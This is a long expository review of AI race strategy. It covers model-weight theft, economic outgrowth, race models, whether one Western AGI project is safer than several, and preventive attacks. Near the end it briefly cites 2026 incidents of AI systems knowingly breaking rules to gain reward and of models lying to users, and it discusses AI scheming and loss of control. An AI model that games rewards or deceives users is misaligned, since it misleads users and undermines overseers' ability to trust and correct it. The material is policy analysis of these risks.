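A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security framework whose highest level would hold off the most determined operations by the best-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it very unlikely that a company could reach level 4 or 5 with quick fixes over a few months. If they are right, a leader that waits until the intelligence explosion has begun before tightening its security will be too late.

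Theft can wipe out most of a lead at once. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a rival and doubles its AI's capability every month, so its AI is 16 times as capable. If the rival steals the latest model and has it running a month later, the leader's AI will be only twice as capable as the rival's. But the rival still needs chips to run the model and improve it. If it has a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies to do its research, and it will start to fall behind again. It can stay close only by stealing repeatedly or getting more chips.

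Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously even though he is confident that superintelligence would be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. His plan needs the United States to develop AI faster and to stop China from stealing it. Part of the case for merging several projects into one is that a single project could protect itself better.

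Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing weights. When a company sells access to its model, a competitor can train its own model on the outputs, a technique known as distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation and partly because adding more data and computing power brings diminishing returns. Public announcements can also reveal useful information. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the announcement alone made it much easier to build similar systems.

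The best-known case of catching up is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. Forethought says that DeepSeek copied and improved on American companies' training techniques. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short companion to a RAND report of the same name, says that R1 appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls on chips. Many people took this as proof that AI leads always erode.

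R1 is good evidence that a rival with fewer chips can catch up when the leader sells its models and advertises its methods, but weaker evidence about a leader that has stopped doing both. It also predates the signs of a research feedback loop, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* places in the past year. Comparisons between released models also leave out any model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have good reason not to release its best one.

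In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that leaks and spying would stop once the explosion was under way. AI systems would be doing all the sensitive research, so no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could get access to them. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to stop the AI systems themselves from leaking, and that hackers would struggle against defenders with much better AI. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and wasn't attacked or put under a severe trade embargo.

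This would not protect a project from theft before the explosion began, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. If, as the commenter argues, no human understands the research well enough to give it away, then no human can check it either, and the leading project would be keeping its secrets by relying entirely on its AI.

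### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than its rivals. Suppose two economies start out equal, and automation lets one grow by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent. The first multiplies by 2.5 every year while the second doubles, so the ratio between them rises by a quarter each year. After ten years the first economy is about nine times as large. At more familiar growth rates, such as 3 and 2 per cent, it would be only about 10 per cent larger.

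The example assumes that the difference in growth rates lasts for ten years. Forethought suggests that it could last because, after AGI, the growth rate itself might rise as an economy gets bigger. With AGI and capable robots, a country could spend its output on making more workers, which it can't simply do now, and those workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

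Its simple version of this argument uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* is a constant. The economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at size 2 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year, and another starts at size 1 and initially grows at 1 per cent, the first is 6 times the size of the second after 40 years and about 51 times after 49. After 50 years the equation makes the larger economy infinite, so it can describe growth only until physical limits intervene. But it shows how a modest advantage in size could become overwhelming, even if both economies had the same technology.

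If countries trade freely, their growth rate depends on the size of their trading bloc, and the rest of the world could form a bloc without the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

The United States might come to produce more than half of world output. It and its allies together already do. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't itself rise eightfold, but if the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States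 about 73 per cent. Britain's share fell again as other countries industrialised, however, so an American lead might not last either.

A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on others. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have trouble replacing ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the chips' circuits. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Because everyone's output would fall by the same proportion, the leader would still have more than half of the total, and it might accept a short slump. More likely, it would withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

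Forethought finds the spread of technology a much more serious objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Preventing this would be difficult because the leader's companies would want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the most profitable use for American AI might be to tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block its own companies' sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

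Forethought concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, and made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies extending their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. An ordinary democratic government would have trouble explaining to voters why it was making them poorer to outgrow other democracies.

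Allies might refuse to join such a bloc if they foresaw that some members could later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Forethought gives the example of a hundred people with equal wealth. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine, but then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away.

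A company would find it harder. Suppose it had a monopoly on advanced AI and had acquired $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion. If its equipment could copy itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought considered this unlikely because it estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. It later added that a software explosion might produce AI capable of building much faster. In either case, the company's own government would have to allow the growth.

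### Simulating the race

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model of two competing economies to examine when an early lead grows and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between the two sides in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. These gaps affect each other because better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use provides both experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware.

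The most important number in the model is λ, the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks without outside influence. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks because the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away. At −0.3, it halves in a little over two years. If λ is positive, the gap grows, and the wider it gets, the faster it grows. At 0.5, it doubles in about seventeen months. Because Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, a leader whose AI is twice as good as the follower's would have AI four times as good after one doubling and sixteen times as good after two. Sytsma counts any positive λ as an intelligence explosion.

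Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of these cases, and they took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. In most of the other 4 per cent, the leader pulled ahead by using its higher income to build more hardware.

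These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of λ that Sytsma chose. He drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which produced an intelligence explosion in about five runs in eight, so the simulation can't show whether an explosion is likely. About 1,500 runs should have had no explosion. More than half of those converged, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap, which suggests that extreme dominance within twenty years is rare without an intelligence explosion.

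Sytsma gets the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of the AI, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied what they could. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.1. Sytsma has to assume how much the leader could keep, which is the question in dispute in the arguments over copying and theft.

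The length of the head start made little difference to whether the economies diverged. Where investment adjusted quickly, leads of three months and two years both produced convergence in about a fifth of runs, though the longer lead raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. The model's equations are linear, so the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows, and the initial gap affects only how soon it becomes large. A real leader might need a minimum lead before the feedback took hold, which the model cannot represent. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

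Sytsma then tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer. The strongest package of measures slows the leader's research and restricts its chips, supply chains and ability to build more hardware. Without an intelligence explosion, this package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it did so in fewer than 12 per cent, and starting earlier raised that to only about a quarter.

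A follower with a fifth of the leader's income probably couldn't impose these measures, though it might if it or a friendly country made a part that the leader couldn't replace. Sytsma simply changes numbers in the model to represent the measures' effects, and leaves out alliances and most other political responses. The model also assumes that AGI can do all human work and stays under control.

### From a long lead to a permanent one

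Even a country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output might not keep that share. Forethought points out that technology will eventually reach its physical limits. The leader would then stop improving and everyone else would catch up, as the rival does in the simple lead model when the explosion ends. To make its position permanent, the leader would need something its rivals couldn't copy.

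Forethought suggests that natural resources, especially the sun's energy, could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep them after losing its technological lead. Forethought is unsure whether a country with, say, 60 per cent of world output could take nearly everything. Its rivals would see the danger and try to claim their own share, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

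A lead of a few months in software might not be enough to take almost all the resources, because the race for them would depend on how fast each side could build machines. The lead formula also applies to machines. If physical capital doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AGI, a four-month head start would give the leader only about 26 per cent more equipment than a rival that started with the same amount. To take almost everything, the leader would need a head start of several years, machines that multiplied much faster, or a way to keep its rivals from leaving Earth.

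## Is one project safer than several?

The number of rivals chasing the leading project may affect how carefully it behaves. Several American companies are building advanced AI, and a government that wanted a single project could merge them or shut down all but the leader. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether a single project would make the world safer.

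Hadshar and Davidson count Western AI development as centralised when only one project does pre-training, the large first stage of training a model. Requiring several companies to get permission before each big training run would count as regulation instead. "Western" mostly means American here, because they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first.

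### Racing at home and with China

A merger would end the competition between American companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to finish first. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. One reader replied that there had been no sign of this "race to the top" over the previous year.

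The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. A merged project would pool the companies' computing power and might move faster, which could reduce the pressure to race. Suppose the United States would reach human-level AI in 36 months and China in 42. The United States could then pause for almost six months to work on safety without losing its lead. If pooling chips cut its time to 32 months, it could pause for almost ten. Davidson and Hadshar think a pause is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival.

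But China might speed up too. If it gained four months, the American lead would be back to six months, and both countries would reach the dangerous stage earlier than without the merger. A merged project could also lose time to bureaucracy, reduced innovation, or Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, however long the lead.

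A reader asked why centralisation would provoke China, since China's incentive to steal a model should depend on what the model can do, not on whether one company or the whole country built it. One author replied that if the United States put all its resources into one project, the merger itself would give China's leaders more reason to believe that AGI matters more than anything else and that America is trying to dominate them. The author agreed that a merger for the sake of safety might look different, but thought a merger to beat China was much more likely.

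How much this matters depends on whether China is already racing as hard as it can. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. If they are right, a crash programme would create much of the danger it was meant to prevent.

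### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the race that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which is a success with probability *s* and a disaster otherwise.

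A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the risk of disaster also rises by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. These effects balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so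 *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to ruin a victory, while reducing safety raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

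The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each know only their own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A team with the highest possible capability is as careful as it would be if neither team knew its capability, and every weaker team is less careful.

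When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*. The leader takes just enough risk that overtaking it isn't worthwhile for the runner-up. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A larger lead would make it safer, which fits Davidson and Hadshar's argument that a longer lead reduces racing.

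Extra teams don't always add danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the teams that take large risks are mainly the weak ones, and in a race of five, a weak team is unlikely to beat the other four. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge and reducing enmity, but a merger could increase enmity. In their model, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities have a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If two of them merge and the merger raises enmity to 1, the chance rises to 50 per cent. A merger of American companies could raise enmity if it alarmed China.

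The model can't be used to estimate how safe a single project would be, because it assumes that full precautions are perfectly safe. In the model, a team with no rivals would face no danger, whereas a real project might take every known precaution and still fail at alignment. The model may also exaggerate the reward for carelessness. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested that teams would need some kinds of safety just to make their AI work in the real world.

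### Power and security

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons why a single project would have more power than any one of several. No other Western company would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have less need to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have less capable systems. It would also work more closely with the government, since several projects would have to share the same president and senior officials.

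They suggest designs that might limit this power. For example, the project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly that shares its technology because of a rule may get the rule changed, whereas a company that would lose customers if it stopped sharing has to continue. Davidson and Hadshar haven't found a convincing answer to what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become hugely powerful.

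Some power would concentrate even without a merger, because one company might pull far ahead of the others. Davidson and Hadshar mention a case in which a merger would spread power. In that case, several American companies would leave China so far behind that the United States could dominate the world, but a clumsy merger would slow America enough for China to keep some power. They put little weight on this case because it depends on so many conditions.

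A single project looks most attractive on security. It would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on each, and access to the government's best protection. But it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. It might also have more employees than the companies it replaced had combined, which would give spies more people to try to recruit. For example, three companies with 100 employees each might become a national project with 1,000.

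One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. If there are three projects and the thief has a one in three chance against each, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is about 70 per cent. Each of the three would have to reduce the thief's chance to about 21 per cent to match the single project. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a theft from any project is equally harmful, though the least secure company's model may be well behind the leader's.

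One of the authors replied that several projects only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. The author expected that the US government could give two to five projects level 4 security on the five-level framework, and perhaps level 5. If that is too optimistic, the case for a merger is much stronger. Even then, centralisation might do more to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the most skill and would have the most reason to try harder.

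### The verdict, and what would change it

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their tentative best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They don't expect it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much, because they think China would probably race harder and regulation could deal with the worst of the racing between American companies.

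They would change their minds if one project could be made secure enough but several could not, if regulating several companies was likely to fail, or if China couldn't speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacked chips. A convincing way to limit a single project's power would also count in favour of a merger, as would a higher estimate of the danger from AI itself. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it.

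Davidson and Hadshar's verdict would also matter less if centralisation was going to happen anyway. Some people expect training to cost too much for more than one project to be viable. Davidson and Hadshar answer that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both make a profit. They also expect heavy government involvement, but the government could use defence contracts and partnerships without merging the projects.

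They think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. The same government would have to design the single project or regulate the several, so a government that would do one badly would probably do the other badly too.

### More draws from the urn

One reader said that Davidson and Hadshar had left out an important argument for fewer projects. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned AIs and others are misaligned, and more projects mean more draws. If each draw has a 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned AI, five independent draws have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one. Extra projects would add this risk even if nobody raced. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that only the first AI matters, so in their model extra teams add danger only by making everyone less careful.

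The reader's argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. If one misaligned system can do more harm than several aligned systems can prevent, an aligned AI that arrives three months earlier doesn't help much. The reader thought attack was easier because people are easy to kill and threaten, and because engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem to favour attackers.

Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She was more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that one good project might save the rest. It could find an alignment method that works for much stronger systems and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that a careful company can make money. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment,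 than one project with a 40% chance of having solved it.

The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. Davidson agreed that companies might refuse, though he thought a project with an aligned AI could still use it to test whether other systems were aligned. He expected good projects to outweigh bad ones at current levels of capability and for the next few years, but said this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

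Both sides treat the draws as more independent than they may be. If every company uses similar training methods, their systems may all be aligned or all be misaligned. Extra projects would then add less danger, but also fewer real attempts at a solution. A single project doesn't guarantee a single draw, because it will train one model after another. The ability to stop training new models is what reduces the number of draws, so a merger helps only if it makes stopping easier.

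One project might be safer than several. Another reader pointed out that fewer people would have to agree before it paused, and that if its researchers saw signs of AI scheming against them, they could investigate before going further. The authors agreed that stopping one project would be easier than stopping many, but they still worried that the people running a project set up to beat China wouldn't want to stop.

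Davidson wrote that there was almost no evidence of AI seeking power by default, and that strong evidence would make every project check for it. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. That is different from seeking power, so it isn't yet the evidence Davidson described. But after companies released models that lied to users, he and his critic had already agreed that customers put less pressure on companies than he had hoped. In the same exchange, a participant who appears to be Davidson wrote that two projects were still probably better than one, and probably better than six.

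### Would a merger slow AI down?

Another reader thought that centralisation would probably slow AI progress enormously, and that this was the most important consideration, which Davidson and Hadshar had missed. When someone asked whether the Manhattan Project had been slow, the reader replied that almost nobody in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it, so the choice then was between one project and none. The reader thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison, because there were many fusion projects in the 1960s and researchers were learning quickly, but progress became very slow once funding went to a few large machines of one design.

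Others disputed the history, arguing that fusion may have needed magnets, materials and electronics that didn't exist in the 1960s. In that case, the field centralised because the problem was hard. AI differs from both cases because private companies are already making rapid progress and can raise huge amounts of money.

Davidson and Hadshar listed slower progress as a drawback of centralisation because it would shorten the US lead over China. One of them accepted that a slowdown could instead be a benefit, since researchers would have more time to solve alignment. But the same author didn't want bureaucracy to slow everything down indiscriminately, because a less competent project might also be worse at safety. A merger would slow only the West, so if China carried on at the same speed, the US would have to choose between using the extra time and keeping its lead.

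### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman object to the race itself, whether the United States enters it with one project or several. They assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They take both assumptions from supporters of racing, without defending them, to criticise the race on its supporters' own terms.

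An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. On this argument, they would be more likely to lose control because a decisive advantage requires the AI to improve so fast that no rival system can keep up. Methods that controlled the previous version may not work on the next, and researchers would have very little time to develop new ones. A race makes this worse by moving money and people from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable.

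If the makers kept control of the AI, the few people in charge could turn it on their own country, as Amadori and colleagues also warn. A project that worked quickly and in secret would also give the public no say in how the AI was built. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a liberal, democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would stay liberal and democratic after winning this way.

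They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument only works with the values given here.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. They therefore think an agreement could work with imperfect inspections. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

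### Attacking the leader first

Katzke and Futerman think a state trying to stop a rival's project before it succeeded would probably attack data centres and chip factories. The attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and would hope to keep the war limited.

Suppose China's leaders think that American domination would be as bad as a nuclear war, and that an American project has a 50 per cent chance of achieving it. They could launch an attack that has a 15 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war but would cut the chance of domination to 20 per cent if no war started. The attack would reduce the chance of either outcome from 50 per cent to 32 per cent. If they thought the project had only a 10 per cent chance of success, the same attack would increase that chance.

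Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and none of them supports the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing, so the United States doesn't need to either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would need buildings, electricity and chips that other countries could detect. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

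If Chinese spies can steal the leader's work, China can keep up. Better security could prevent the theft, but that would give China more reason to attack. A merger could also make an attack easier, because concentrating the work in a few well-guarded places would leave fewer targets to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman cite as evidence a war game about a race to very advanced AI, in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game can show that people who accept its premises find such an attack reasonable, but its players don't risk their own cities as real leaders would.

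Rendall and colleagues doubt that an attack on a rival's AI programme is likely at present. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to stop the programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might accept that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

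A government might strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. But governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two of them may judge the balance of power very differently.

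### Where a defender of racing can resist

Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they later conclude that the assumptions behind a race imply a high probability of it. Their argument supports only the claim that rapid progress makes it more likely. If alignment turned out to be easy, the risk could double and still be small. Their argument about democracy has a similar gap, because a defender of racing can accept that an American win would endanger American democracy and still think that a Chinese win would be worse.

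A defender can also argue that a decisive advantage need not come suddenly. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that a leader might pull away gradually, which would leave more time to keep the AI under control. They think this is less likely, since rivals would see the result coming and would have time to copy the leader or attack it.

The claim that China is either unaware of superintelligence or ready to fight over it omits the positions in between. A government can believe in superintelligence enough to fund a project but not enough to risk nuclear war, as in the example with a 10 per cent chance of success. If China hasn't yet noticed the potential of superintelligence, the United States might race now to be safely ahead when it does, but an American race is one of the things most likely to make China notice.

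The payoffs in the trust dilemma can also be disputed. A state that races alone gets only 2 in the example because Katzke and Futerman think even a winner would probably suffer war, loss of control or tyranny. If its leaders valued racing alone at 9, they would hold back only if they thought their rival was at least 50 per cent likely to hold back too. If they valued it at more than 10, they would race whatever the rival did.

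Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational state would build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, unless the United States also counted the risks of war and of losing its democracy.

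Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would make the race safer, because the United States could give up part of it to spend longer on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States got that far. It also assumes that American leaders would use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

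The best argument for having one project build AGI first may be that an agreement not to race could become hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be easy because superintelligence would need enormous data centres, but they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, think that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. A defender of the one-project plan can conclude that an agreement would only postpone the race. But a delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment, which is also why Aschenbrenner wants a lead.

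## How would the winner stop others from catching up?

A country that builds AGI first has to use its lead before others catch up. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern challenges supporters of racing to say what the United States would do with its lead if it built and demonstrated AGI a year, or at most two, before China. China's leaders would then know that AGI can be built, have a growing idea of how to build it, and fear that they would soon be too late.

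Gwern lists some possible answers. The United States could hack China's AI programmes, seek a United Nations ban backed by air strikes, share or license the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. He asks supporters of racing to choose one and explain why a government would carry it out instead of settling for something easier. A strategist who privately favours sabotage won't be the one giving the order. Gwern also rejects the answer that the AGI will think of something, since its workable ideas may be the ones its owners have already refused to carry out.

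### Sabotage

Once one side has a large enough lead, it could use its AI to interfere with its adversaries' AI development, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Sabotage is more likely to slow a rival than to stop it, because it destroys equipment and data but leaves the rival with its researchers and most of what they know. If an attack set China back by six months, a one-year American lead would grow to eighteen months, but then China would start making progress again. To keep China where it is, the United States would have to repeat the attack every six months, even though China would have learned from the last one and moved its work somewhere safer. Later attacks might get easier as American AI improved, but sabotage would still mainly give the United States time to carry out some other plan.

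A government might well order a small covert operation, but an attack large enough to cripple a national AI programme would be hard to keep covert and could start a war with a nuclear power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. They may already have most of what they want, and so gain little from ruling everyone else. They may follow rules, such as never attacking first, even when breaking them would benefit them. They may be unsure that the advantage is real. People who plan to seize power together also have to worry that a smaller group among them will then overthrow the rest.

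### A ban under threat of force

The leader could instead forbid everyone else to build AGI and threaten to attack anyone who tried. The United Nations is unlikely to authorize this because China can veto Security Council resolutions, so the leader would probably have to issue the threat itself.

The threat works only if the rival believes it. Suppose that, on some scale of national loss, China would lose 50 by giving up AGI and 80 if the United States attacked its programme. China does better by giving in only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 62.5 per cent. Its leaders might reasonably put the chance much lower, because they know that American leaders know China could retaliate against American cities. The threat would be far more believable if the United States could disarm China without suffering retaliation, but that requires a much larger advantage than having AGI first.

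A ban would also have to last for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI. Inspectors would need access to data centres for that whole time, and they would have to detect smaller and smaller amounts of hardware as better algorithms reduced how much was needed. Every new American president would have to be willing to carry out the threat. China would have to accept permanent inferiority to the United States, which would have exempted itself from its own ban.

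### Bargaining and sharing

Governments would find it much easier to negotiate than to use the other options, but negotiation would still depend on those options for bargaining power. Aschenbrenner's plan, for example, ends in a deal with America's adversaries. If China expects to have AGI in a year anyway, every month of talks improves its position, so it can agree to meet, argue over details and wait. The United States has bargaining power only if it can make waiting worse for China during that year, through sabotage, threats or very fast growth. Negotiation may still be a better way to use the strength that those options provide.

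The United States could share the model with China by giving it a copy or by selling it access. If China had a copy, it would have less reason to fear being dominated, but the United States could never take the copy back. Giving China a copy would also end the American monopoly and double the number of governments that could misuse the model or lose control of its successors. If the United States instead kept the model in American data centres and sold access, it could cut China off in a dispute. Knowing this, China would have good reason to keep building its own model, perhaps by training it on answers bought from the American one.

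A government that had spent years denying China advanced chips would have trouble explaining why it was now giving away the AI it had tried to stop China from building. It could argue that building AGI first let it attach conditions, such as safety standards. But such conditions are hard to enforce once others have a copy of the model. A government willing to share AGI at the end might also have done better to offer an agreement at the start, when both sides could have avoided the expense and danger of racing.

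### Simply growing

The easiest option for a government would be to do nothing about rivals. It would collect taxes while companies sold the technology, and put off the difficult decision. If AGI raised growth from 3 per cent to 10 per cent for the year before a rival's AGI arrived, the leader's economy would by then be only about 7 per cent larger than otherwise. Growth can keep a leader ahead only if it is much faster or lasts much longer than this, and if the leader can stop the technology from spreading.

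The leader could use the year for defense instead. A reader of an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested that a project with safe AI could make people harder to harm, for example by developing vaccines quickly. It could also threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach compromises. This approach would not require disabling a competitor that had done nothing wrong. The reader later acknowledged that less cautious projects could overtake the leader, because a careful project spends time and money on safety.

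### The pivotal act

People who fear extinction from AI think any developer's mistake could kill everyone, so some of them concluded that the first careful project would have to stop all the others. By contrast, a state that wants to stay ahead of China can tolerate an AGI project in an allied country, or a small one that will never matter militarily.

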